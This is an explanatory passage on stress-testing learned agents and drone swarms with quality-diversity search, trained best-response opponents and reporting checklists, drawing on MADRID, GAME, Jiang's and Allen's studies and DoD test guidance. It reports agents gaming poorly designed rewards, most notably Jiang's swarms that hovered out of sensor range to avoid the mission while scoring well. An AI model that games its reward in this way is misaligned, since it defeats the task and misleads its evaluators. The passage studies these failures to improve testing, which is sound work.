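Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, used MAP-Elites to look for mistakes by TiZero, a learned team for a football simulator. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing system and was the best team available for the full eleven-a-side game. The search method, MADRID, varies the starting positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players. Its opponents are 48 copies of TiZero from different stages of training and three scripted teams, and it does not evolve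 new ones.

The archive divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball starts. Each of the 51 opponents has its own set, for a total of 8,160 cells.

Scoring a situation by whether TiZero concedes a goal would fill the archive with hopeless positions, such as an opponent alone in front of an empty goal. MADRID instead estimates TiZero's regret, which measures how much better another team would have done in its place:

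regret = other team's result against TiZero − TiZero's result against a copy of itself

A match is worth 1 to a team if it scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if neither side scores. MADRID runs each match four times. Suppose the other team scores in three of its matches and draws the fourth, for an average of 0.75. TiZero, starting from the same positions, concedes in one match and draws the other three, for an average of −0.25. The regret is the difference, 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1. If both teams always score from those positions, the regret is 0 and the tester learns nothing from them.

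On random starting positions, TiZero did slightly better than the other teams, so a random test would have confirmed it as the strongest. In about 90% of the situations MADRID stored, a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero. A version of MADRID that kept the archive but always tried fresh random positions also found mistakes, but they were less serious, which suggests that building on stored situations helped.

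The replays made the failures easy to understand. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot from poor angles, and ignored teammates with a better chance of scoring. In some positions it shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted and tended to block opponents rather than tackle them, so an opponent with the ball could sometimes walk past three defenders and score.

Each regret is an average over only four matches, so a tester should rerun a stored situation before reporting its regret. There are also far more filled cells than weaknesses, because a team that hasn't learned the offside rule can make the same mistake all over the pitch.

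### Collecting tactics for both sides

MADRID leaves TiZero fixed. Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites, or GAME, collects varied tactics for both sides by letting them adapt in turn. Its developers come from the IT University of Copenhagen and armasuisse Science and Technology, the research arm of the Swiss defence procurement agency. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* describes the following loop, with these numbers for its battle-game test:

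1. Create 100 random Blue tactics and freeze them.
2. Give each frozen Blue its own archive, with room for 25 Reds.
3. Pick a frozen Blue at random, breed a new Red from the stored ones, and simulate a battle between them. Store the Red in that Blue's archive if it behaves differently enough or beats a similar Red. Do this 100,000 times.
4. Put all the stored Reds together, divide them into 100 groups by behaviour, and keep the best of each group.
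5. Play these 100 Reds against the 100 frozen Blues.
6. Freeze the Reds and evolve Blue against them in the same way, using the results of step 5 to start the new archives.

An image-recognition model called CLIP converts frames from a video of each battle into 2,560 numbers. Battles with similar numbers count as similar behaviour, so nobody has to choose features such as direction or altitude. When an archive is full, GAME finds the two cells whose centres are closest together. If a new battle is further from every centre than those two are from each other, GAME gives it a new cell and removes one of those two. The archive therefore spreads out over the kinds of battle that occur.

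In the test, each side had 160 units, with 32 each of spearmen, archers, cavalry, healers and grenadiers. A unit could see 15 metres on a map 100 metres wide. All the units on a side followed the same behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions such as healing a nearby ally that is close to death. A tactic's score depended on how much of the enemy's health it destroyed. Each run lasted 20 generations, or two million battles, and the researchers ran every version of the algorithm three times.

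They removed or changed parts of GAME to see which ones mattered. The table compares each version with the full algorithm.

| Change | Variety of battles | Strength of the best tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Store one tactic per opponent instead of 25 | Much lower | No significant difference |
| Ignore scores and store only new behaviour | Slightly higher | Lower |
| Describe battles by the units' positions | Much lower | Lower |
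| Describe battles by their length and the health left | Much lower | Lower |
| Start each generation without earlier results | Similar | Lower |
| Prefer shorter behaviour trees | Similar | Lower |

The researchers conclude that all the parts are necessary for finding the best tactics. The first row casts doubt on whether storing many tactics per opponent is necessary, although that version's results varied most between runs. The comparisons of strength also used only three runs, with the ten best tactics per side taken from each. Tactics from the same run are related, so the statistical tests probably make the differences look more certain than they are.

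The variety column somewhat favours the full algorithm, because it measures how different the battles look, which GAME is designed to increase. The measure also reduces the descriptions of the battles to two dimensions that capture only 32% of their variation.

In all three runs of the version that preferred shorter trees, units came to attack either the farthest enemy in reach or a random one. Choosing targets at random spreads the damage and avoids wasting attacks on an enemy that is already dying, while choosing distant targets keeps a side's grenades away from its own units. The arms race over attacking and healing Blue's archers appeared in only one of three runs. An analyst who had only one of the other two runs would have had little warning of it, despite two million battles and an algorithm designed to find variety.

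All these battles used the same random seed, so the tactics might have depended on particular lucky events. The researchers replayed one run's final tournament with another seed. The rankings barely changed, with correlations of 0.963 for Red and 0.961 for Blue, so they are fairly trustworthy. Individual battle scores changed more, by 0.18 on average on a scale where 1 means destroying all of the enemy's health, so a single impressive result is not reliable.

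The study also compared GAME with one-sided searches in two other games. In a card game, searches against one fixed deck filled about twice as many cells as GAME did. But when the two methods' decks played each other, GAME's best decks were significantly stronger in seven of ten comparisons, with no significant difference in the other three. In a wrestling game for soft robots, the one-sided search also covered more kinds of behaviour but produced weaker robots. The study did not make this comparison in the battle game.

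### Choosing opponents by the trouble they cause

GAME's fourth step chooses the next opponents by how their battles looked, but battles that look different may pose the same problem. A battle's appearance also depends on both sides. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, January 2026) proposed choosing opponents by their results. Its Ranking method plays every stored tactic against all the current opponents and ranks the opponents by how well they do against it. Two tactics count as different if they produce different rankings.

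In the opening table of interception rates, concentrating does best against a massed attack, followed by spreading out and then holding a reserve. Against a split attack, the order is spreading out, holding a reserve, then concentrating, so Ranking treats the two attacks as different challenges. Suppose Red also masses its drones from the east, and concentrating, spreading out and holding a reserve stop 70%, 40% and 10% of them. This attack may look new on video, but the Blue tactics rank in the same order as they do against the original massed attack, so Ranking treats the two massed attacks as one challenge.

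Another method, Pareto, favours a tactic if no other tactic does at least as well against every opponent. The researchers compared the two methods with GAME's original selection by behaviour and with random selection.

They also proposed six measures for a collection of tactics. All six come from a tournament against the opponents that every compared method produced:

- Win rate is the highest share of opponents that any one tactic beats.
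- Elo score is the rating of the best tactic, which gives more credit for beating strong opponents.
- Robustness is the best worst-case score of any one tactic.
- Coverage is the share of different challenges, judged by rankings, that the collection includes.
- Expertise starts with the collection's best score against each opponent and takes the lowest of these.
- The adversarial QD score is the smallest number of opponents needed to beat every tactic in the collection at least once.

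The table shows three of them applied to collections of Red attacks from the opening example. Red's score is the share of its drones that get through, and a score below 0.5 is a loss.

| Red's collection | Robustness | Expertise | Adversarial QD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Split, decoys | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Split, decoys, mass | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 |

Robustness stays at 0.2 because every attack has a Blue tactic that stops it. Expertise rises because the collection contains a strong attack against each Blue tactic. Expertise is the more useful figure for a tester who wants a library of attacks to try on future swarms.

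The researchers ran each selection method 20 times on three games: Pong, a chase between a cat and a mouse, and a chase with two pursuers and two evaders. Every method used 1.5 million evaluations per run. Ranking used some of these for the extra matches it needs to choose opponents, while methods that don't need these matches used the evaluations for more search.

Ranking had the best or joint-best win rate, Elo score, expertise and adversarial QD score on both sides of all three games. The largest gap was in the cats' expertise, which was 0.81 with Ranking, 0.47 with selection by behaviour and 0.48 with random selection. A score above 0.5 means the cat catches the mouse, so Ranking's collections typically included a cat that could catch each mouse, while the other two methods typically left at least one mouse that none of their cats could catch.

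Selecting by behaviour worked about as well as selecting at random. This casts some doubt on the fourth step of the battle-game test, which selected by behaviour, although the new study did not repeat that test. Coverage was a poor guide to usefulness. Among the pursuers, random selection had slightly higher coverage than Ranking but lower expertise.

The three games are much simpler than a battle between swarms, and small neural networks played all of them. Beating every tactic in a collection never took more than about three opponents, which Anne and colleagues take as a sign that the games contain few distinct ways to win. A battle between real swarms may contain many more, and playing every stored tactic against every opponent would then take more computation.

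### What variety does not ensure

Failures that involve different behaviour can have the same cause. SwarmFlawFinder's thousands of failed missions, for example, had only 15 root causes. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) tests learned controllers for parking, driving and walking, and groups failures by the path or movement that led to them. It counts each group as a unique failure, so two cars that leave the road at different bends would count as two unique failures even if the same steering error caused both.

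*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) comes somewhat closer to identifying causes. It tests robot controllers that act on camera images and written instructions, and it groups situations by how the controller's own network represents them. Each group counts once and is scored by its highest failure rate. But the network may represent two situations differently and fail in both for the same reason. The Go attacks suggest this risk, since people saw one weakness where the network had to learn each variant separately. An engineer can test for a shared cause by repairing Blue against one stored attack and then rerunning the others. The attacks that stop working probably depended on the same flaw.

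In the attack by Li and colleagues, one hostile member is meant to mislead its team. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that the team may fail only because it has lost a useful member. In the paper's own experiments, making one member act at random was enough to raise a team's failure rate sharply. To show that Red manipulated the others, a tester should compare Red with a member that acts at random or does nothing.

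Varied attacks can also be unrealistic. MADRID can place 20 players in positions that no real match would reach, and an archive of attacks may include many that exploit errors in the simulator. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) restricts the adversary to tactics that would be a best response to at least one possible partner, which rules out pointless sabotage. This restriction makes sense when testing how an agent copes with odd but well-meaning teammates, but it is less suitable for a military enemy, whose whole purpose may be sabotage.

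A search can fill its archive and still miss attacks, because the cells describe only the features that someone chose or that a video shows, and Red can use only the actions that the simulator allows. An empty cell may mean that the attack is impossible or that the search missed it. Directing the search better is also difficult. In *From Admission to Retention*, Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026) used a simulated arm and two walking robots to look for signs that a stored solution would produce lasting additions to the archive. Choosing parents by the most promising signs did no better than choosing them at random, and relying heavily on the signs lowered the QD-score.

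## What a failed attack search says about robustness

When a search ends without beating Blue, or leaves a cell empty in its archive of attacks, either Blue has no serious weakness that Red could exploit under the simulator's rules, or the search missed one. The result alone doesn't show which, and a missed attack always makes Blue look better than it is.

### A bound that points one way

Any Red tactic that a search finds, r′, is either Red's best response to Blue or a less damaging tactic, so

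u(b, r′) ≥ min over r of u(b, r)

Subtracting both sides from the value of the game, v, reverses the inequality:

v − u(b, r′) ≤ exploitability of b

Blue's payoff against r′ is therefore an upper bound on its worst-case payoff, and the gap calculated from r′ is a lower bound on Blue's exploitability.

In the opening table of interception rates, a concentrated Blue has a worst case of 0.2 and an exploitability of 0.3. A search that finds the split attack gets both numbers right. If the search finds only decoys, the tester reports a worst case of 0.5 and an exploitability of zero. If it finds only the massed attack, the tester reports 0.8 and −0.3. True exploitability can't be negative, so the tester could tell from the −0.3 that the search had failed, but only if they knew v.

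Apart from noise, more searching can only lower the worst result found, so a contractor whose swarm has to pass such a test has little reason to search hard.

Nobody knows v for a realistic swarm. Timbers and colleagues add the two sides' gaps together, which cancels v, but the sum doesn't show how much of the total is Blue's. A tester comparing two Blues doesn't need v either, because the difference between their exploitabilities is the difference between their worst cases. But if the search finds a worst case of 0.6 for one swarm and 0.5 for another, the first may still be weaker, because its true worst case could be 0.3. Giving both searches the same budget helps, but the search method may still suit one swarm better than the other. The first GPS-spoofing tool that Yao and colleagues built worked on one swarm algorithm and found nothing on the other.

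A search that samples Red tactics cannot guarantee that Blue never does worse than some figure, because that requires an argument covering every Red tactic. A computer can check every tactic in a small game, and a mathematical proof may cover one narrow property of a swarm, such as a minimum distance between drones.

### Training an approximate best response

Timbers and colleagues developed a general test of game-playing programs, called approximate exploitability, based on the search for a best response. They freeze the program under test and train an opponent against it. Before each move, the opponent simulates many continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who will win. In games with hidden information, such as poker, it also uses the frozen program's policy to infer which cards that program is likely to hold. The network learns from the simulations and the results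 of finished games.

Tracking hidden information this way is practical only when there are fairly few possibilities. A tester would probably need a simpler learning method for a swarm whose drones could be almost anywhere.

The researchers first tried the test on games small enough to solve exactly. In Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, the trained opponent found 93% of a learned player's true exploitability and 86% of the true exploitability of a player that moved at random. The search fell short in both cases, even though a computer can calculate an exact best response in this game in 30 microseconds.

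They also compared it with local best response, an existing method designed for poker that looks only a short way ahead and assumes the other player will keep calling. The table shows how much of the true exploitability each method found for three very simple players in a larger poker game.

| Player under test | Trained opponent | Local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
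| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Moves at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

The two methods each missed about a third of one player's exploitability, but for different players. A tester who ran both and kept the more damaging result would have found at least 98.9% of the exploitability in every case.

A strong opponent is not necessarily a good test. Timbers and colleagues matched the learned Leduc player against a nearly unexploitable one, which won only 30% of what a best response could have won. Such a player is hard to beat, but it doesn't specifically target its opponent's mistakes.

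In chess, the opponent learned to exploit an early version of the program, trained on 50,000 batches of data, but not versions trained on 100,000 batches or more. The researchers think the opponent never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. They suggest starting the opponent with a network trained on games that the program plays against itself.

Repeat runs gave similar results, but the final program could beat Stockfish, a standard chess engine, only up to level 5. Stockfish's higher levels were probably a harder test than the opponent trained specially to beat the program. A tester might easily have taken the similar results as confirmation that the program was robust.

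Repeating a search protects against bad luck, up to a point. If each independent run has a probability q of finding a serious attack, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. Ten failures in a row are compatible with q as high as 26%, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. After sixty failures, that upper limit falls to about 5%. But a low q doesn't show that the swarm is robust. If every run starts without a useful learning signal, as apparently happened in chess, q can be close to zero however weak Blue is.

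The reward also affects what Red can find. If Red scores only for a complete victory, it may never win and so never start learning. Partial credit for each drone destroyed gives it something to learn from, but it may then chase stragglers while the rest of Blue completes the mission. RSFuzz similarly missed stalled missions because its score favoured crashes. One solution is to train some Reds with partial credit and others without it, then judge them all by whether Blue's mission failed.

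Training an opponent to find attacks takes a lot of computing. The chess and Go experiments used 68 of Google's specialised processors for a day. Even in Leduc poker, the trained opponent took about five million times as long as the exact calculation, so the method makes sense only where an exact calculation isn't feasible.

### The tenfold advantage that disappeared

Jiang's swarm study shows how a small search budget and a poorly designed reward can distort a measure of exploitability. Jiang, the sole author of the August 2026 preprint, works at the company Appsofa and ran all the experiments on one consumer graphics card.

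In the main scenario, 25 Blue drones cross a simulated map to reach a defended objective. Red has six armed assets (three fixed air-defence sites and three mobile interceptors) and two jammers that cut Blue's communications. Blue succeeds if at least 30% of its original drones (eight) are at the objective at the same moment within 200 time steps.

Jiang compared a hand-written controller for Blue with four learned ones. The simplest learned controller trained against scripted interceptors. A second trained with communication links that failed at random, and a third with priorities that changed between engagements, such as putting survival ahead of speed. The fourth, the full method, combined both additions with policy-space response oracles, so that Blue and the interceptors trained against each other's stored tactics. The table gives the share of missions each controller completed against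 scripted interceptors, averaged over five training seeds for the learned controllers.

| Blue controller | No links dropped | 75% of links dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 100% | 100% |
| Trained against a scripted Red | 27% | 35% |
| The same, with failing links in training | 35% | 62% |
| The same as the second row, with changing priorities | 0% | 4% |
| Full method with self-play | 0% | 1% |

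In a second set of runs with five new seeds, the self-play Blue completed no missions, while the version trained with failing links completed between 71% and 89% of them.

To measure exploitability, Jiang froze a Blue controller, trained new Red interceptors against it and recorded Red's average reward over 20 engagements. Red's reward was the negative of Blue's, so a lower figure meant Blue was harder to exploit. In the first version of the experiment, the Blue trained by self-play appeared about a tenth as exploitable as the Blue trained against a script.

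Jiang then found that both Blues had learned to avoid the mission. The drones' inputs did not include the objective's location, and the reward penalised them for coming within range of Red's sensors, even when they were out of range of its weapons. Hovering at a safe distance therefore scored well. The tenfold gap came from small differences in how the two swarms avoided danger.

Jiang gave the drones the direction and distance to the objective, rewarded each drone that reached it, and counted only Red's weapon range as risky. The share of drones that had to arrive together also fell from 50% to 30%. Red's average reward was then −0.39 ± 1.08 against the Blue trained on a script and +0.24 ± 0.31 against the self-play Blue. Jiang withdrew the claim of a tenfold advantage and concluded that the study had not shown any advantage for self-play.

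The numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations across the 20 engagements. Dividing each by the square root of 20 gives standard errors of about 0.24 and 0.07, so the difference of 0.63 is roughly two and a half times its own standard error. Chance variation between engagements is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, which favours the Blue trained against a script. But these figures don't measure how much the result would change with another training seed or another attempt to train Red, and neither do the five seeds in the table of completed missions.

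Red's training was also very short, at 80 updates of eight engagements each, or 640 engagements, compared with 4,800 for the Blue trained against a script. The full method's 1,280 updates took 49 minutes for a swarm of this size, so 80 updates take about three minutes. A search a hundred times longer would have fitted into a few hours. Only the three interceptors could learn, because the air-defence sites and jammers do not move.

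Even a perfect search for attacks would have revealed little about the robustness of the self-play Blue, because it almost never completed the mission in the main tests. Between 84% and 90% of its drones survived those tests, but a swarm can avoid losses by not attempting the mission. The learned Blues' reward was not a reliable measure of mission success either. In one trial before the changes, the average reward rose from −0.28 to +0.04 during training while the success rate stayed at exactly zero.

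The hand-written controller completed every mission against the scripted interceptors, so a learned Red had room to reduce its success rate. Jiang's exploitability comparison did not include this controller. Training interceptors against it would have been a better test of whether a working swarm could withstand an adaptive enemy.

### A good defence against intruders that do not react

In Allen's study at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, also from August 2026, Blue almost always completed its mission, but Red could not react to Blue. Between 10 and 16 Blue interceptors defended 4 to 8 sites against 8 to 12 Red intruders. The interceptors flew at 70 to 80 metres per second and the intruders at 45 to 55. The evasive intruders made one to three sharp turns at times fixed before the engagement began.

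A defence counted as successful only if it stopped every intruder. Sending each interceptor after the nearest intruder stopped 80.2% of intruders but succeeded in only 14.6% of engagements. A better baseline, which spread the interceptors over the intruders, succeeded in 94.6% of engagements, and the game-theoretic method succeeded in 96.8%. Allen ran the last two methods on the same 500 sets of starting conditions and calculated a 99.9% probability that the game-theoretic method was better.

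That probability applies to intruders that follow a schedule. Running 50,000 engagements instead of 500 would make the estimate more precise but would not extend it to intruders that turn away when an interceptor approaches. Allen lists reactive intruders among the cases still to be simulated.

A tester could freeze the game-theoretic defence and train intruders that can see it. The defence's success rate against those intruders would be an upper bound on its worst-case success rate. The 96.8% success rate is also an upper bound, but a very loose one, because nobody was searching for a better attack.

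### What to report when a search fails

Reporting only that the search found no successful attack omits most of what readers need to judge that result. The weaknesses in these studies, and in the earlier ones on cycling and overfitting, suggest a minimum set of results to publish.

| Result to report | Mistake it helps to catch |
|---|---|
| Blue's lowest payoff found at several search budgets | Stopping too early |
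| Every restart, including failures, from at least two search methods | Bad luck, or an attack that one method tends to miss |
| The search's record on swarms with known flaws | A search that cannot find anything |
| Cross-play between all saved Blues and Reds | Cycling and forgotten skills |
| Payoffs against held-out opponents | Overfitting to the training opponents |
| Mission success and losses, with and without an enemy | A Blue that is safe because it does nothing |
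| What Red could see and do, and what it was rewarded for | Attacks that the set-up ruled out |

The first row matters because the ranking of two swarms can change as the search continues. In this invented example, each figure is the lowest interception rate found so far.

| Simulations spent on Red | Swarm A | Swarm B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 100,000 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
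| 1,000,000 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A tester who stopped after 10,000 simulations would choose swarm B, which has the more serious weakness. Swarm B's rate is still falling at the end of the search, so 0.60 is probably not its worst case. Swarm A's flat line is more reassuring, but a search that never finds a useful attack also produces a flat line.

Swarms with known flaws help show whether a search failed because the swarm is robust or because the search is weak. An engineer can undo a repair, such as the two lines that made Adaptive Swarm's leader wait for stragglers, and check whether the search finds the flaw again. If the search misses most of the reintroduced flaws, its failure against the repaired swarm is very weak evidence of robustness. Finding nearly all of them makes that failure better evidence, although known flaws may be easier to find than unknown ones.

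Starting some runs from the best known attack also helps. The search can keep that attack if it finds nothing better, so its result will be no worse than an existing script. Other runs should start from random tactics, because a search that always starts from the same attack may never move far from it.

Held-out opponents should come from several sources. Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) reports that when a German project simulated fights between uncrewed fleets at sea, tactics from large language models usually lost to those from specialised AI agents. A swarm tested only against the language models' tactics could have looked stronger than it was.

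Mission success needs a clear definition, preferably chosen before the test. In Jiang's single-seed trials, the success rate was zero when 50% of the drones had to reach the objective and peaked at 2.6% when only 30% had to, while the average reward hardly changed. Publishing the number of drones that reached the objective would let readers apply their own threshold.

### Checking whether an exploit is real

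When a search does find an attack that beats Blue, the attack may work only in the simulator. Timbers and colleagues found an example in Go. Their opponent learned to keep playing until the board was nearly full, when the program they were testing passed and lost. Human players would have removed the opponent's hopeless stones and counted the game as a win for the program, but most computer Go software leaves those stones on the board. The program had misjudged the position under the rules it was playing by, so the weakness was real in computer Go but would not matter if the game were scored the way people score it.

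Allen's simulator contains a shortcut that an adaptive Red might exploit. The simulator updates positions once a second, so a fast drone can fly past its target between updates. To avoid missing these interceptions, it lets an interceptor score a hit from a distance. This distance is greatest when the interceptor approaches slowly from behind, and shrinks to about 3 metres when the interceptor and its target meet at high speed.

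With typical values from the study, an interceptor flying at 75 metres per second behind an intruder flying at 50 closes at 25 metres per second and can score a hit from about 76 metres away. If the intruder turns to face the interceptor, they close at 125 metres per second and the hit distance falls to 3 metres, so they will usually pass each other between updates without a hit. A learning Red might therefore discover that it is almost impossible to catch when it flies straight at the interceptors. Allen left out intruders faster than the interceptors for a related reason, which was that interceptions at very high closing speeds would be artefacts of the simulation.

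An engineer can start with a quick check by rerunning the attack with new random numbers, shorter time steps, and slightly different speeds and sensor ranges. An attack that works only with one-second updates probably depends on the simulator. One that still works after these changes is worth trying in a more detailed simulator, with realistic aerodynamics, radio delays and sensor errors.

The test in the new, detailed simulator should use Red's tactic, not its recorded flight path, because Blue will move differently there and a reactive attack has to respond to what Blue does. If the attack then fails, it may have depended on an error in the first simulator, or it may only need adjusting. Continuing the search briefly in the detailed simulator can help show which.

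Replaying attacks removes false alarms, but it can't reveal attacks that the first simulator made impossible. If that simulator assumes perfect radio links, no search in it will find that Blue fails when messages arrive late. Some of the search therefore has to run in the detailed simulator, even if it can try far fewer tactics there.

### Live flights and human opponents

Live flights test things that even a detailed simulator may get wrong. In April 2017, the research agency DARPA held a contest at Camp Roberts in California, where student teams from the US Army, Navy and Air Force academies flew swarms of up to 25 drones against each other. The shots were simulated, but the aircraft, radio links and weather were real. The teams designed their own tactics, so the contest was closer to cross-play among a few human-made swarms than to a search for the best attack on one of them.

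A live programme can rarely fly enough engagements to establish robustness by itself. By the same calculation as for repeated searches, a swarm that is undefeated in ten engagements could still lose a quarter of the time against the same opponent. The few flights available are better used to test the most damaging attacks found in simulation. An attack that works in the air confirms a weakness, but a failed one is harder to interpret because the pilots may have needed more attempts to execute it correctly.

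People can also look for attacks that a program would miss. They may draw on experience from outside the simulator, or notice an odd habit in Blue and work out how to exploit it. To do this well, they need to play the same frozen Blue many times, because in a single exercise they may discover a weakness too late to use it. Even years of play offer limited assurance, since Go players had used KataGo for about three years before researchers published the attacks on it.

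The US Marine Corps is setting people against an adaptive AI opponent in its "Mindgame" tournament. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026), published in October, reports that the online wargames include drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The organisers scheduled the games from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. The AI comes from the company Strategy Robot, and the announcement says it uses game theory to change its plans during a game instead of following a script. Active and reserve service members, government civilians and defence contractors could apply, and the best players will win prizes.

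The tournament is mainly a test of the human players, who will get a language-model tool to help them review their games. It could also test the AI, since every player has a reason to look for its weaknesses. The organisers would need to let people play the same version repeatedly and save the plans that beat it, which could serve as held-out opponents for later versions. A low win rate for the players would be weaker evidence about the AI's robustness, especially if most of them had only a few games to learn.

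### What US test guidance requires

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a US Department of Defense directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, calls for realistic tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a system will work as expected, including against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The department also requires measures that give confidence that systems are robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

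The Department of Defense's previous version of the directive, from 2012, required testing and training to "ensure" that a weapon would work as expected against adaptive adversaries. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, pointed out that "sufficient confidence" is a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because searching a sample of enemy tactics cannot ensure that every untested tactic would fail.

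The reference to realistic and practicable countermeasures means that attacks relying on simulator errors would not count against Blue. But an intruder that follows a fixed schedule is not an adaptive adversary, so a result like Allen's could be only part of the evidence. Someone still has to decide which countermeasures are practicable, and therefore what Red may try. If they exclude jamming, for example, a failed search gives no confidence that the swarm can cope with it.

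The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives more detailed advice but is not a directive. It recommends adversarial testing, among other methods, and suggests that dedicated red teams keep trying to make a system fail after it enters service. It also recommends deciding in advance which behaviour is acceptable and how much risk to tolerate, so a tester who follows it must decide how much damage is too much before the search ends.

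The guidebook also describes a way to find problems without searching for an opponent. Before flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, a team of experts traced how instructions and feedback passed between the people, software and aircraft. They looked for control actions that could be dangerous if they came too early, too late or not at all. The aircraft had already gone through the required safety reviews, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. A similar analysis of a swarm could suggest weaknesses for Red to target, as well as flaws outside the simulator.

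The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets binding procedures for operational testing, which checks whether a system can do its job in realistic conditions. Testers must withhold some test data from the developers, including examples unlike those in training. For a swarm, the closest equivalent is a set of withheld opponents that react to Blue, since recorded enemy movements cannot adapt. The manual also requires testers to record unexpected behaviour and to validate any simulation they use to supplement live data.

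The manual says it does not apply to reinforcement learning, and that the department will update it when test procedures for such systems mature. It can cover swarms with hand-written rules as autonomous systems, but does not yet provide procedures for swarms that learned their tactics by playing against an opponent.
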